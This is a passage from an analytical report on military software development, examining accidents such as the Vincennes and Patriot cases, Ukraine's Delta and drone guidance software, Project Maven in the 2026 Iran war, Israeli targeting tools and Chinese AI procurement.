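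Developers may also miss a hazard because they don't know how people will use the system. Near the end of the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery failed to stop a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. The Patriot's computer tracked missiles less precisely the longer it ran. Engineers had written a fix, but nobody hurried to install it because they doubted crews would run the computer for long without restarting it.

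Testers or users may find a hazard when it is too late to redesign the system at a reasonable cost. The military then fields the system and leaves its crews to cope with the hazard.

Two older theories put the main cause elsewhere. Normal accidents theory, which Charles Perrow set out in 1984, holds that accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both tightly coupled and complex. Tightly coupled means that each failure sets off the next before anyone can step in, and complex means that parts affect each other in ways nobody foresaw. In 1979, for example, US warning computers reported a major Soviet missile attack after someone loaded data from a training tape just as a circuit briefly failed. The numbering of the training messages happened to continue from the last real one. Tight coupling requires central control, while complexity requires decisions by people on the spot, and an organization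 can't fully provide both.

High reliability theory is more optimistic. It holds that some organizations can run dangerous technology safely if they train well, learn from small failures and defer to experienced operators. Much of its evidence comes from the US Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers and submarines.

| Theory | Evidence that would favor it |
|---|---|
| Software development lifecycle | Developers knew of the hazard, or users could have pointed it out early, and better training would not have removed it |
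| Normal accidents | The accident came from a combination of events that nobody could reasonably have predicted |
| High reliability | Well-trained, rested crews use the same software safely |

### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Its Aegis combat system, which tracks aircraft and directs missiles, correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing. But a sailor told the captain that the plane was descending, as an attacking fighter might.

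Aegis displayed a plane's altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to compare successive readings in their heads or on paper. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on warships in Vietnam, argued in the 1970s for adding an indicator of the rate of change. His managers replied that the display had little room, that the radar's wide beam could distort the calculation, and that the Navy had never asked for it. Jaffe told Ding that the Navy discussed the software requirements with RCA in a single meeting of a few hours, and that its representatives were senior officers who had never operated such systems.

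Jaffe was recalling an argument from nearly fifty years earlier and has a stake in having been right. A GAO report is better evidence because its interviews ended before the accident. It found that crews in the Navy's Aegis tests could guess when and from where an attack would come, so even the users who tried the system did not do so under realistic pressure.

The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. It suggested that the sailor had unconsciously distorted the data to fit an expected attack, or had mistaken the plane's decreasing distance for its altitude. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, nevertheless asked the Navy to consider showing "ascending" or "descending" on the ship's large screen. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus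 Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that the Pentagon planned to modify the displays and discipline no one.

Crowe doubted, however, that the altitude error decided the outcome. The captain heard the false reports only 20 to 30 seconds before deciding to fire. The plane had taken off from an airfield that the military also used, was heading for the ship and had not answered warnings. It could also have attacked from its true altitude. The missing indicator made an error more likely, but adding it might not have saved the airliner.

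A better example for Ding's theory in the US Department of Defense inquiry is how the crew came to identify the airliner as an F-14 fighter. An operator selected the plane on a device that sends radio queries to aircraft and displays their replies. The selection marker moved with the plane, but the area from which the device collected replies stayed at the airport until the operator moved it by hand. The operator probably received a reply from a military aircraft on the ground and mistook it for the airliner's. The inquiry recommended looking for a way to make the area follow the selected plane. It also noted that the Navy's identification tools were designed mainly for the open ocean, where a ship rarely watches a busy airport. Early trials close to shore might have exposed the problem.

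Human error also contributed. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, a sailor who checked the flight schedule failed to find Flight 655, partly because the room was dark, the flight was late, and the schedule crossed a time zone.

Normal accidents theory also has some support. Kristen Dotterway, a naval officer who studied the case, thought Aegis had given the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to a US aircraft landing on a carrier, so anyone who asked about the old number would have heard about a descending plane. The inquiry found no second aircraft sharing the airliner's new number, but this does not rule out confusion over the old one. Ding replies that the risk was foreseeable and that Aegis should at least have alerted operators when it changed a number.

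### The Patriot in Iraq, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, three of the Patriot's 12 engagements involved friendly aircraft. Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. In the third incident, a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16, but the Patriot did not fire. The F-16's pilot destroyed the battery with a missile, and nobody was hurt. Twelve engagements are too few to give a reliable error rate.

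The most important evidence is that the Army already knew about the faults. The Patriot's system for telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones had performed poorly in training exercises. Testers had also found that the Patriot could mistake an aircraft for a missile that homes in on radar, but the Army neither fixed this nor taught crews about it. In 2005 a Defense Science Board task force said it was puzzled that nobody had pushed hard enough for a fix. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute to decide, so better training could have helped only to a limited extent.

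An Army review of the incidents began as a study of how alert Patriot crews were. After widening its scope to 20 years of the system's development, it warned against blaming the crews too much. The warning is more convincing because the review had first looked to the crews for an explanation. But much of Ding's evidence on how the Army and the contractor Raytheon developed the Patriot comes from one expert, Hawley.

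The other theories also explain part of what happened. The crews were inexperienced and trusted the automation too much, and failing to warn them of a known fault was a training failure. Before the F/A-18 incident, nearby Patriot radars following the same aircraft had apparently produced false tracks that looked like ballistic missiles, which would have been hard to predict. Leaving a known fault in place may also be a matter of money and priorities, since even a program that releases software every month can leave a fault unfixed if it gives the fault low priority.

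The faults also made the Patriot less useful to its own side, because its radars locked on to friendly aircraft so often that American pilots were afraid to fly near the system.

### The USS McCain, 2017

On August 21, 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore, and the collision killed 10 sailors. The ship's commander had switched its navigation system to a backup mode about an hour earlier. In this mode, one station could take over the steering from another without approval from the crew there. The crew then believed they had lost steering.

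While they tried to recover it, a sailor used a touch screen to slow the ship. Task & Purpose explains that the controls for the two propellers were not linked then, so one propeller kept turning much faster than the other and the ship swung toward the tanker. If the controls had been a pair of physical levers, the sailor could have felt that they were out of line.

In *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, names the probable cause as poor Navy oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures on the bridge. The backup mode was a contributing factor. The board also concluded that the touch-screen design made the crew's errors more likely, and Ding relies on this conclusion. But other findings, reprinted by PassageMaker, include the crew's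 failure to radio a warning, which left the tanker's captain without information needed to avoid the collision. The crew on watch were also acutely fatigued, and neither problem came from the software.

gCaptain reports that the navigation system had run for years without a major incident because sailors found ways to work around its flaws. This supports high reliability theory, since other crews managed with the same software. However, the theory also praises experienced operators who bypass procedures when they need to, and on the McCain this did harm. The commander had come to prefer the backup mode partly because some of the automatic functions were hard to understand, and the backup mode removed safeguards.

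The evidence is strong that the developers neglected users. Crews regularly disabled the touch screen to avoid moving the rudder by accident, and the Navy had not consulted its own human-factors specialists. After the collision, the Navy surveyed crews, who overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls, and in 2019 it announced that it would bring back physical throttles. The Navy could have learned of this preference much earlier by testing the touch screen on one small ship.

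### The Kabul airlift, 2021

The one success Ding cites is the planning software that Kessel Run, the Air Force software factory, supplied for the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021. The Air Force used it to schedule arrivals and departures while flying out more than 120,000 people in 17 days. The software began to fail intermittently when the number of flights exceeded what its designers had planned for.

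Within 12 hours, the developers added computing capacity and fitted more missions into each display. They rehearsed the changes on a separate copy of the system while liaison officers told them what the planners needed. Brian Beachkofski, who led Kessel Run at the time, told Ding that this would have been impossible if the Air Force had developed the software for a single large release.

The case is good evidence that Kessel Run could repair software quickly, but weaker evidence that its methods prevent accidents. Years of iterative development had not prepared the software for such a heavy load. The ability to add computing capacity also depends more on where software runs than on how closely its developers work with users. And the planners had more time than a Patriot crew. A mistake could have left an aircraft without fuel from a tanker, or forced it to land in a country that would not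 accept its passengers, but either would have taken more than a minute to happen.

### How strong the evidence is

All four cases are American, because Ding had access to American records and interviewees. The three accidents were fairly hard tests of the software development explanation, since other scholars had already attributed them to complexity or poor training. But all three systems came from waterfall development, as did most US military software of the time, including software that never contributed to an accident. Only one case, a single mission, involved iterative development.

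Ding also counts an accident in the theory's favor if poor development made the system too complex or made its crew's job harder. Almost any software accident could pass this test. Ding's stricter test requires a known hazard that did not make the system more complex and that better training could not have removed. The Patriot comes closest to passing it, and the McCain passes in part. The Vincennes is the least certain, because the captain might have fired anyway.

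The Navy may provide a better test because it is moving Aegis to continuous development. *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma* (Schmidt and Guertin, 2026) reports that the Navy updated Aegis software at sea in 2024. Researchers could compare Aegis's safety record before and after the move to continuous development, but they would have to count near misses as well, since major accidents are rare.

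### Whether iterative development is safer

The three accidents are a good reason to doubt some Pentagon project managers' belief that strict requirements make waterfall development safer, at least when users have little say in those requirements. But the accidents are much better evidence for the early feedback in iterative development than for its frequent releases.

Each release can add faults as well as remove them. Suppose a program makes *n* releases a year, each with a probability *p* of adding a serious fault that takes *d* days to find and fix. The expected number of days a year on which forces use software with a new serious fault is then roughly:

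*fault-days = n × p × d*

With invented numbers, the results could look like this:

| Program | Releases a year | Chance of a serious new fault | Days to find and fix | Fault-days a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1 | 10% | 180 | 18 |
| Fast, well tested | 12 | 2% | 7 | 1.7 |
| Fast, poorly tested | 12 | 10% | 30 | 36 |
| Fast, well tested, rarely used | 12 | 2% | 180 | 43 |

The poorly tested program would still beat the slow one if it could find and fix each fault in under 15 days. The formula is somewhat biased against fast programs because it omits old faults, such as a bad display, that a slow program may leave unfixed for years.

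The system in the last row resembles nuclear command and control. Real warnings of attack are so rare that ordinary use reveals few faults, and one fault could be catastrophic. Ding accepts that continuously releasing software without settled requirements may be unsuitable there. Officers could still try out the displays in a simulator before engineers settle the design.

### What carries over to AI

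AI systems also have displays and operators, so much of Ding's argument applies to them. If a targeting program shows a confidence score without the reasons for it, an officer with one minute to decide can easily misuse the score. Early users could also tell developers which conditions are missing from the training data, much as sailors could have told RCA about crowded coastal waters.

But users can't foresee every fault in a trained model, because its behavior depends on data and training as well as code. A crew that can spot a missing altitude indicator on a display can't see that a model has learned to recognize tanks by the mud around them. Finding that fault requires testing the model on tanks in other surroundings. Fixing it may be easier than redesigning Aegis, because developers with the right data can retrain the model without rebuilding the system around it.

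Schmidt and Guertin warn that the Pentagon can now field software faster than it can test it. They cite an AI guidance system that failed under electronic jamming, which is common in war. Both once headed the Pentagon's independent test office, which has since lost staff, so they have some interest in defending its work. But they propose automatic tests after every change and limited trial releases that developers can quickly withdraw, and both measures are compatible with fielding software quickly.

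Simulation can replace only some live tests, because a simulator also needs checking against reality. The F-35's combat simulator was ready only after Lockheed had built more than 1,000 of the jets. Schmidt and Guertin add that cutting tests can slow adoption, because troops may avoid a system they don't trust, as pilots avoided the Patriot.

Investigators will also need records when an AI system contributes to an accident. Aegis tapes showed that Flight 655 was climbing, although four members of the crew believed it was descending. For an AI system, investigators would need the sensor data, a record of what the model displayed to the crew, and the release records that developers already need to replace models safely.

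## Observations of software and AI in current wars

Audits and accident investigations show how military software is built and how it fails. Wars add evidence about how much difference working software makes against an enemy trying to defeat it. That evidence is hard to interpret because most of the figures come from governments and companies with something to defend or sell, and because no battle can be repeated without the software for comparison.

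### Delta, Ukraine's battle-management system

Ukrainian soldiers open Delta in a web browser or on a phone to see a map of enemy and friendly positions and add what they have seen. The Center for Strategic and International Studies reports in *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* that a volunteer group called Aerorozvidka began building Delta in 2016 for troops in the Donbas, and that the Ministry of Defense took it over in 2023. Scroll.media's *DELTA Officially Adopted by All Defense Forces* gives a slightly different history, in which some of the volunteers joined the army, built the first version in a military unit, and ended up in a ministry center launched in 2021. The center now works much like a medium-sized software company.

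Delta's developers began with one tool and added others as the war required them. When drone crews kept jamming each other and competing for radio frequencies, the team built Mission Control, a shared timetable that crews were using to plan about 106,000 flights a month by late 2024. A territorial defense battalion wrote a program for analyzing drone video, and the center improved it and connected it to Delta. The center also built Avengers, an AI system that finds military equipment in video. In September 2024 the ministry said Avengers was detecting about 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week.

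Delta had more than 30 releases in 2022, or about one every 12 days. The Pentagon's Software Acquisition Pathway requires one release a year. A Ukrainian officer quoted by NATO Allied Command Transformation said that requests from the front drive the new features. Delta runs on cloud servers, so a unit can get a new version the next time it connects, without installers fitting it vehicle by vehicle as they did with Britain's Bowman radios.

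The institutions moved much more slowly than the developers. Ukraine's defense forces formally adopted Delta in August 2024, eight years after the volunteers started work on it. A year later the defense minister ordered its use at every level and, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI war room just got real* (2025), made it the military's only operational tool for exchanging data. Until then the military had also used other systems for this, including one popular with artillery units that was only partly integrated with Delta.

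Official claims about Delta's effect are hard to use. Digital State, a Ukrainian government site, credits it with precise targeting that neutralizes up to 2,000 enemy assets a day. Kohanets reports in *AI-Powered Battle Network* that the minister later said Delta had verified more than 130,000 destroyed or damaged targets since its launch. At 2,000 a day, Ukraine would have reached that total in 65 days, so the daily figure must describe an exceptional day or rest on a looser standard. Neither figure shows how many of those targets Ukraine would have hit without Delta.

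CSIS attributes the speed of development mainly to wartime urgency and a widespread belief that technology will decide the war. Foreign help also mattered, since Delta's servers are abroad, out of reach of Russian missiles, and front-line units often connect through Starlink, an American satellite service. But urgency can't be the whole explanation, because volunteers had already been working on the map for six years when Russia launched its full-scale invasion. A ministry that started from nothing in February 2022 would have had no system to update every 12 days. Delta is therefore fairly good evidence that software capacity built before a war helps during it. It reflects less well on Ukraine's peacetime defense ministry, since volunteers did the early work.

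### Guidance software for drones

Most Ukrainian attack drones are small first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers by watching live video. Russian jamming can cut the radio link, and so can the ground when the drone flies low. With guidance software, the pilot picks a target on the screen, and a computer on the drone steers toward it for the last part of the flight without needing the link.

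CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that companies build this software by retraining a publicly available vision model on a small set of images from their own combat flights and social media. The ministry also lets companies train models on selected military data inside a protected environment. The models are small enough to run on a cheap chip, and developers can retrain them quickly when conditions change. Companies sell the result as a module that fits many kinds of drone. The Decoder describes one, called ZIR, that is about the size of a bar of soap. The developers encrypt the code because an enemy can copy the hardware within weeks.

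Ukraine's government has registered these modules as separate products, which makes them easier to buy in quantity. In 2024 the armed forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, equal to about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones Ukraine built that year.

The same CSIS study estimates that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that successfully engage their target from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. If each drone has the same chance *p* of success, the average number needed for one success is:

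*drones per success = 1/p*

At a 15 percent success rate, each success takes about 6.7 drones on average, and at 75 percent, about 1.3. A guided drone is therefore worth buying as long as it costs less than five times as much as an unguided one. The study also reports that a mission now takes one or two drones instead of eight or nine. This roughly agrees with the formula but provides little confirmation, because it may be the same estimate expressed another way.

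The improvement is probably real, but its size is doubtful. The study draws on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, who sell the modules, and its author, Kateryna Bondar, is a former adviser to Kyiv (Breaking Defense, 2025). Success means only that the drone arrives within a "reasonable radius" of the target, which may not destroy it. And when only one drone in 200 has the software, commanders may well give it to their best crews. If those crews were already succeeding 40 percent of the time, a rise to 75 percent would be a large gain but less than a doubling.

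Soldiers can also learn the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day, while learning to fly a drone by hand used to take many hours of practice. For an army short of people, shorter training could matter as much as the hit rate.

Russia adapted in two ways. It changed its camouflage and decoys, so Ukrainian developers have to keep retraining their models on new images. It also fielded large numbers of drones that unreel a fiber-optic cable behind them, and Ukraine had to catch up. The cable carries the video and the pilot's commands, so jammers can't interrupt them and hills don't block them. It adds weight and can snag, but it solves the same problem guidance software was meant to solve, without AI. Steckler reports that a growing number of drones in Ukraine now use these cables.

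Russia and Ukraine each build millions of unmanned systems a year, and cheap hardware explains the scale of the drone war better than software does. Steckler finds that the performance of most first-person-view drones still depends on the pilot's skill, even though many now include some AI. In December 2024, Ukraine carried out an assault near Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry, but people steered the machines remotely. Software more plausibly explains why some drones hit more often than others. Free vision models from abroad can't explain a Ukrainian advantage, because Russia can download them too. Ukraine added combat data and developers who could use it quickly.

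### How the Pentagon built Maven

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel and intelligence officer, ran it day to day. After six months of development, the team sent its first algorithm to the Middle East. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that within a week the algorithm was recognizing people, vehicles and buildings with about 80 percent accuracy.

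Analysts in Somalia had a worse experience. Katrina Manson, a reporter who wrote a book on Maven, described it in an interview, *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026). The software judged each frame of video separately, so its labels flickered on and off, and it labeled everything in sight. The analysts soon stopped using it. Maven's managers then sent someone who worked beside the analysts and persuaded them to try again. He or she also helped with details such as whether to mark a person with an outline or a solid blob, which might hide a weapon. Skeptics began to change their minds when the algorithm found someone hiding in bushes whom no human had noticed. Manson says the technology remained unreliable for years afterward.

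Google, an early partner, left the project in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over the user interface. This became the Maven Smart System, which puts information from many sensors on one map and lets staff choose a target, compare the aircraft or guns that could hit it, and send the order. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Cukor said that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it. If that is roughly right, much of the gain came from connecting databases and only some from AI.

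The Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys at short notice to crises, did the most to make the system useful. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes the corps's approach. Developers built, tested and released software in 90-day cycles timed to match regular exercises called Scarlet Dragon, some of which used live ammunition. The corps set goals instead of fixed requirements, and its commander judged progress by how efficiently the staff found and struck targets. Company engineers worked next to the soldiers. When bad weather made an algorithm less accurate, the soldiers worked with the developers to improve it. Soldiers also switched off algorithms whose accuracy had dropped. At least 21 companies took part, and the program sometimes gave two of them the same task to see which did it better.

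In an exercise, the corps used about 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. That is a very large reduction in staff, even allowing that an exercise is easier than a war and that many of Probasco's interviewees had helped build the system.

Maven is the best evidence that the Pentagon can build good software in peacetime. The corps had early feedback from users, which OCX lacked, and it faced no national emergency. But it also had protection from senior officials, unusually flexible research contracts, and companies that sometimes worked at a loss. The Pentagon did not order that the Maven Smart System become a program of record, with an established place in the budget, until March 2026, when Maven was nearly nine years old.

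### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. The US military had recently added Anthropic's language model Claude to Maven, though the Pentagon has since fallen out with the company over limits on military use. The figures that officials and analysts quote most often measure different things:

| Daily rate | Targets |
|---|---|
| Processed, before computer vision | Under 100 |
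| Processed, with computer vision | 1,000 |
| Processed, with computer vision and Claude | 5,000 |
| Struck by US forces, first 24 hours | More than 1,000 |
| Struck by US forces, after three weeks | 300–500 |
| Struck by US forces, average over 38 days | About 340 |

The first three rows come from an anonymous official at the agency that ran part of Maven, and measure how fast staff could handle targets but not how often the targets were correct. The last row comes from the official total of 13,000 targets. The US military was striking about 7 percent as many targets as it could reportedly process, and computer vision alone would have been fast enough for the average day. Adding Claude therefore can't explain the number of strikes, although Claude may have helped staff choose among targets or deal with ones that appeared suddenly.

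Small Wars Journal lists aircraft maintenance, crew rest and the time needed to develop targets as other factors that set the pace, and Maven addresses only the last of these. The first day's 1,000 targets are also weaker evidence than they look, because planners can prepare an opening list before a war. Palantir's technology chief, quoted in Rudaw, said that preparing a thousand targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq took 50 to 100 analysts six months, while one person did the equivalent in two weeks for the Iran war. An executive has an incentive to choose a flattering comparison, but even if it is accurate, it means that the US could assemble such a list without modern AI, given enough people and half a year.

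The Pentagon's own evidence is mostly about how much the military uses AI. Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* reports that classified use of Maven rose 89 percent in a month, and that daily use reached about 20 billion tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write. Staff evidently either wanted to use Maven or were ordered to. The Pentagon declined to give examples of what Maven produced in the war, and both the Pentagon and Palantir declined to discuss its performance with Al-Monitor (2026).

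There is less evidence on accuracy, and it is less favorable. In tests that Manson reported for Bloomberg in 2024, analysts at the 18th Airborne Corps identified objects correctly 84 percent of the time and Maven about 60 percent. Those tests predate the current system, and soldiers review its suggestions, so Maven's score doesn't give the error rate for the strikes on Iran.

On the first day of the Iran war, a US missile hit a girls' elementary school in Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, and other reports put it above 170. The building had once belonged to a military base. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that a preliminary military assessment found that US intelligence maps did not show that the building had become a school, and that it was put on an AI-generated target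 list without adequate human supervision. Officials told The New York Times that human error was a more likely cause than new technology. Both accounts can be true, because an outdated map is a human error that becomes more dangerous when software turns maps into target lists faster than people can check them. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November.

The school strike in Minab shows why usable data is one of the five parts of software capacity. Even if the military had updated Maven daily, it could still have hit the school, because nobody had corrected the record of what the building was.

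During the 2019 raid in Syria on the leader of the Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the people inside were farm workers on their way home, and that two died and one lost an arm. The US military rejected the survivor's claim. If this account is right, Maven correctly detected the vehicle, and the mistake was in judging why it was there.

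Shabibi also examined Somalia, where civilian harm rose after Maven arrived in December 2017, and found no evidence that the software had reduced it. This is a fair objection to the claim that AI makes strikes more precise, but it doesn't prove that Maven caused the increase, because the number of strikes that used Maven is still classified and the United States had loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia earlier in 2017.

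Iran's drone and missile launches fell rapidly after the first four days of the war, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, though they did not stop. This military result did not lead to strategic success. O'Connor reported in late November that Iran was still attacking US forces and that the Strait of Hormuz was effectively blockaded. In July the US commander had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was "mostly exhausted," and a military gains very little from processing targets faster once it has run out of good ones.

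Air superiority explains the volume of strikes at least as well as software does. Once Iran's air defenses had weakened, American aircraft could fly closer and drop cheaper short-range bombs, of which the US has many more. Even with Maven, the US could not have carried out 13,000 strikes without air superiority, but it managed large bombing campaigns in 1991 and 2003 with much worse software. Maven's main effect seems to have been reducing the number of people needed to plan such a campaign.

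### Why Replicator delivered hundreds of drones

Replicator tried to bring the lessons of Ukraine to the US military, but in two years it delivered hundreds of uncrewed systems instead of thousands, partly because the services preferred products they already bought. A lack of money alone doesn't explain the shortfall. Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) lists $1 billion in funding and requests, which would buy about 10,000 Switchblade drones at $100,000 each. But Replicator also had to pay for software and for drone boats that can cost far more than a Switchblade.

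Software was a large part of the Pentagon's trouble in fielding drone swarms. Responsible Statecraft's *DoD promised a 'swarm' of attack drones. We're still waiting* summarizes a Wall Street Journal investigation, which found that the Pentagon struggled to obtain software that could command large numbers of different drones at once. Some systems were unreliable, and others were unfinished or existed only as concepts when officials chose them.

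During a Navy test off California in July 2025, one autonomous boat stalled, and while officials tried to fix a software fault, another boat ran into it and vaulted over its deck. In an earlier test, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and threw the towing boat's captain into the water. Reuters reports that both accidents involved human error and software failures, including poor communication between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. The Pentagon then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with one of those suppliers. The July failure recalls the late integration in OCX and the F-35.

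Replicator's goal was also harder than Ukraine's. Ukraine's drone boats cost about $250,000 each, and people steer most of them remotely. The US wanted boats that could move in swarms without human command, at up to a few million dollars each. Operating in the Pacific also requires much longer ranges than the front in Ukraine. Some of the shortfall therefore came from the ambitious goal, and a simpler remote-controlled boat might have arrived on time.

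Former officials defend the program. One told a seminar covered by MeriTalk that thousands more drones were on contract, and that an Army brigade that had owned no modern drones now counted Replicator's among its deadliest weapons. The brigade's commander had left a long list of things to fix. The list is a good sign because users were telling developers what was wrong, but it came near the end of the two years. The Pentagon's inspector general has evaluated whether the chosen systems meet the needs of US forces in the Pacific, but the evaluation is classified.

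Weak software capacity explains the missing swarm software and the boat accidents, but not why factories couldn't build simple drones faster. The US also lacked Ukraine's urgency, because it was working to a deputy secretary's deadline while Ukraine was fighting an invasion.

### Israel's targeting software in Gaza

Israel's armed forces write much of their own targeting software. Unit 8200, their signals intelligence unit, recruits talented conscripts and trains them as programmers and analysts, so the military gets engineers it could not afford to hire at market rates. Many later start or join technology companies, and some return as reservists.

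The most detailed account of the software comes from +972 Magazine, which interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers in 2024. They described Lavender, a program that scored people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants, and the Gospel, which recommended buildings to strike. They said Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war and that officers sometimes spent only 20 seconds approving a name. A check of several hundred cases reportedly found Lavender right about 90 percent of the time.

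The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants, described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said that analysts examine each target independently. If the 90 percent accuracy figure held for everyone on the list, about 3,700 people were listed by mistake. The real number could be higher or lower, because it depends on who counts as a militant, and the check used the military's own judgment of that.

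The Israeli military announced that it had struck 11,000 targets in the first 23 days of the war, or about 478 a day. Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, documented more than 6,000 civilians likely killed in the first month. Software may have contributed by supplying targets faster than staff could examine them. But the officers also said that commanders accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant. Accepting those deaths was a judgment about values, in Goldfarb and Lindsay's sense of "judgment", and even perfectly accurate software would not have changed it.

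Israel's daily bombing rate in Gaza was higher than the American average in Iran, and Israel reached it more than two years earlier, without the language model that the US had added to Maven. Gaza is tiny and close to Israeli air bases, and it had no real air defenses. Israel also had American bombs. Israel probably got its targeting tools so early because it had in-house programmers, but geography and control of the air better explain how much it bombed.

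### Whether wartime practices would last

Some of what made these programs fast would be hard to keep in peacetime. Many Ukrainian soldiers run military applications on personal or donated phones. Delta's developers built a secure environment for those phones, but in late 2024 its use was still voluntary. A peacetime security official might reasonably refuse to approve this. The ministry's center already struggles to hire engineers, as government bodies usually do, and some of its current engineers may leave once the danger passes. Maven has a similar problem on a smaller scale, since companies can't work at a loss for long and the officers who championed it have to move to new posts.

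Better evidence may already exist in Ukraine. Mission Control records the time, place and purpose of each drone flight, and crews often add notes on jamming. Analysts could use those records to compare each crew's results before and after it received guidance modules, on similar targets and under similar jamming. This would largely remove the bias that arises when the best crews get the best drones. Ukraine has good reason not to publish the results, because Russia could read them.

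## Comparisons of the United States, China, Russia and Europe

Ukraine has good reason to keep its drone records secret, and other governments also hide information that would help an enemy. Anyone comparing states' software capacity has to start with what each state lets outsiders see, which varies a great deal.

### What outsiders can measure

Five indicators would cover most of what an analyst needs, but no state publishes all of them:

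| Indicator | United States | China | Russia | European states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often new software reaches users | For some programs | No | No | Rarely |
| Time to get an authority to operate | Estimates only | No | No | Rarely |
| Share of developers who work for the government | No reliable count | No | No | Rarely |
| Procurement notices | Many | Many unclassified ones | Few | Many |
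| Time from order to fielding | For major programs | Hints only | Hints only | For programs that auditors examine |

The time from order to fielding is the most useful of the five measures because it includes all the other delays. Only the United States publishes it regularly, and the GAO's average of more than 12 years for major programs reflects ships and aircraft more than software.

The other indicators are easy to misread. A ministry can raise its release count by splitting one update into ten. Security approval may be quick because the reviewers are efficient or because they are careless. Scientific American quotes an expert who said that even installing Microsoft Office in the Pentagon "takes months and months and months," but this is anecdotal.

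Procurement notices record what a military bought, but not whether anyone used it. The United States publishes far more of them than China does, yet the details of its AI contracts can be hard to get. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on records of the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI that The Intercept had to sue to obtain.

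Openness also makes a state look worse, so a ranking based on known failures would put the most open state last. GAO and the Pentagon's test office describe American failures in detail every year, while a Chinese program that went as badly as OCX could remain unknown abroad. Axios' *The Pentagon's software-hardware tug of war* reports that a commission of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, drew on more than 60 interviews and concluded that the Pentagon lacks "sufficient software expertise." Nobody could conduct that many interviews in Beijing about the Chinese military.

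### What the Chinese military buys

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), publish some of their unclassified purchases. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) first studied the AI-related ones in 2021, using 343 contract notices from April to November 2020. *Raw Data Used in the Production of Harnessed Lightning* contains these notices. CSET reported that most of the 273 suppliers were private technology companies founded after 2010. According to The Record's *China’s PLA has made ‘extraordinary progress’ in procuring AI for combat*, the study also concluded that the PLA seemed to be spending about as much on AI as the US military. That estimate is now old, and 343 public notices are limited evidence for it.

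McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, used a much larger sample, 2,857 notices from January 2023 to December 2024. They found the notices with keyword searches and language models, and checked some of the models' output by hand. They defined "AI-related" broadly, including virtual reality and smart manufacturing as well as vision models and autonomous vehicles.

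The PLA published 1,039 of these notices from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, a rise of 20 percent. (McFaul and colleagues give 16 percent, which doesn't match their own counts.) The total value rose by only 12.5 percent, so the growth came from more contracts rather than larger ones.

Most of the Chinese contracts are small. The 2,090 notices that include a price add up to $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each. The Pentagon requested about $1.8 billion for AI in fiscal 2025 alone, but comparing the two totals is poor evidence of who spends more, because the Chinese total leaves out all classified contracts. A public contract of $256,000 might pay for a prototype or a single tool, but not for a system like Maven.

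China's state-owned firms and research institutions with defense ties still lead, making up 11 of the 15 organizations that won the most contracts. The most successful state firms were CETC (military electronics), CASC (missiles and spacecraft) and NORINCO (land weapons).

This ranking understates the importance of private suppliers. Nearly three-quarters of the 338 organizations that won at least two contracts were companies that report no state ownership. Together they won 764 contracts, more than either the state firms or the research institutions, but only about three each. Some probably have undisclosed state ties.

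China's leaders have long wanted this kind of participation. Under the policy of military-civil fusion, introduced in 2007 and later central to Xi Jinping's defense plans, the PLA is supposed to draw on civilian technology and make arms suppliers compete. McFaul and colleagues can't tell whether the policy produced the new suppliers, because China's AI industry was growing anyway and young companies need customers.

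### Whether China adopts AI faster

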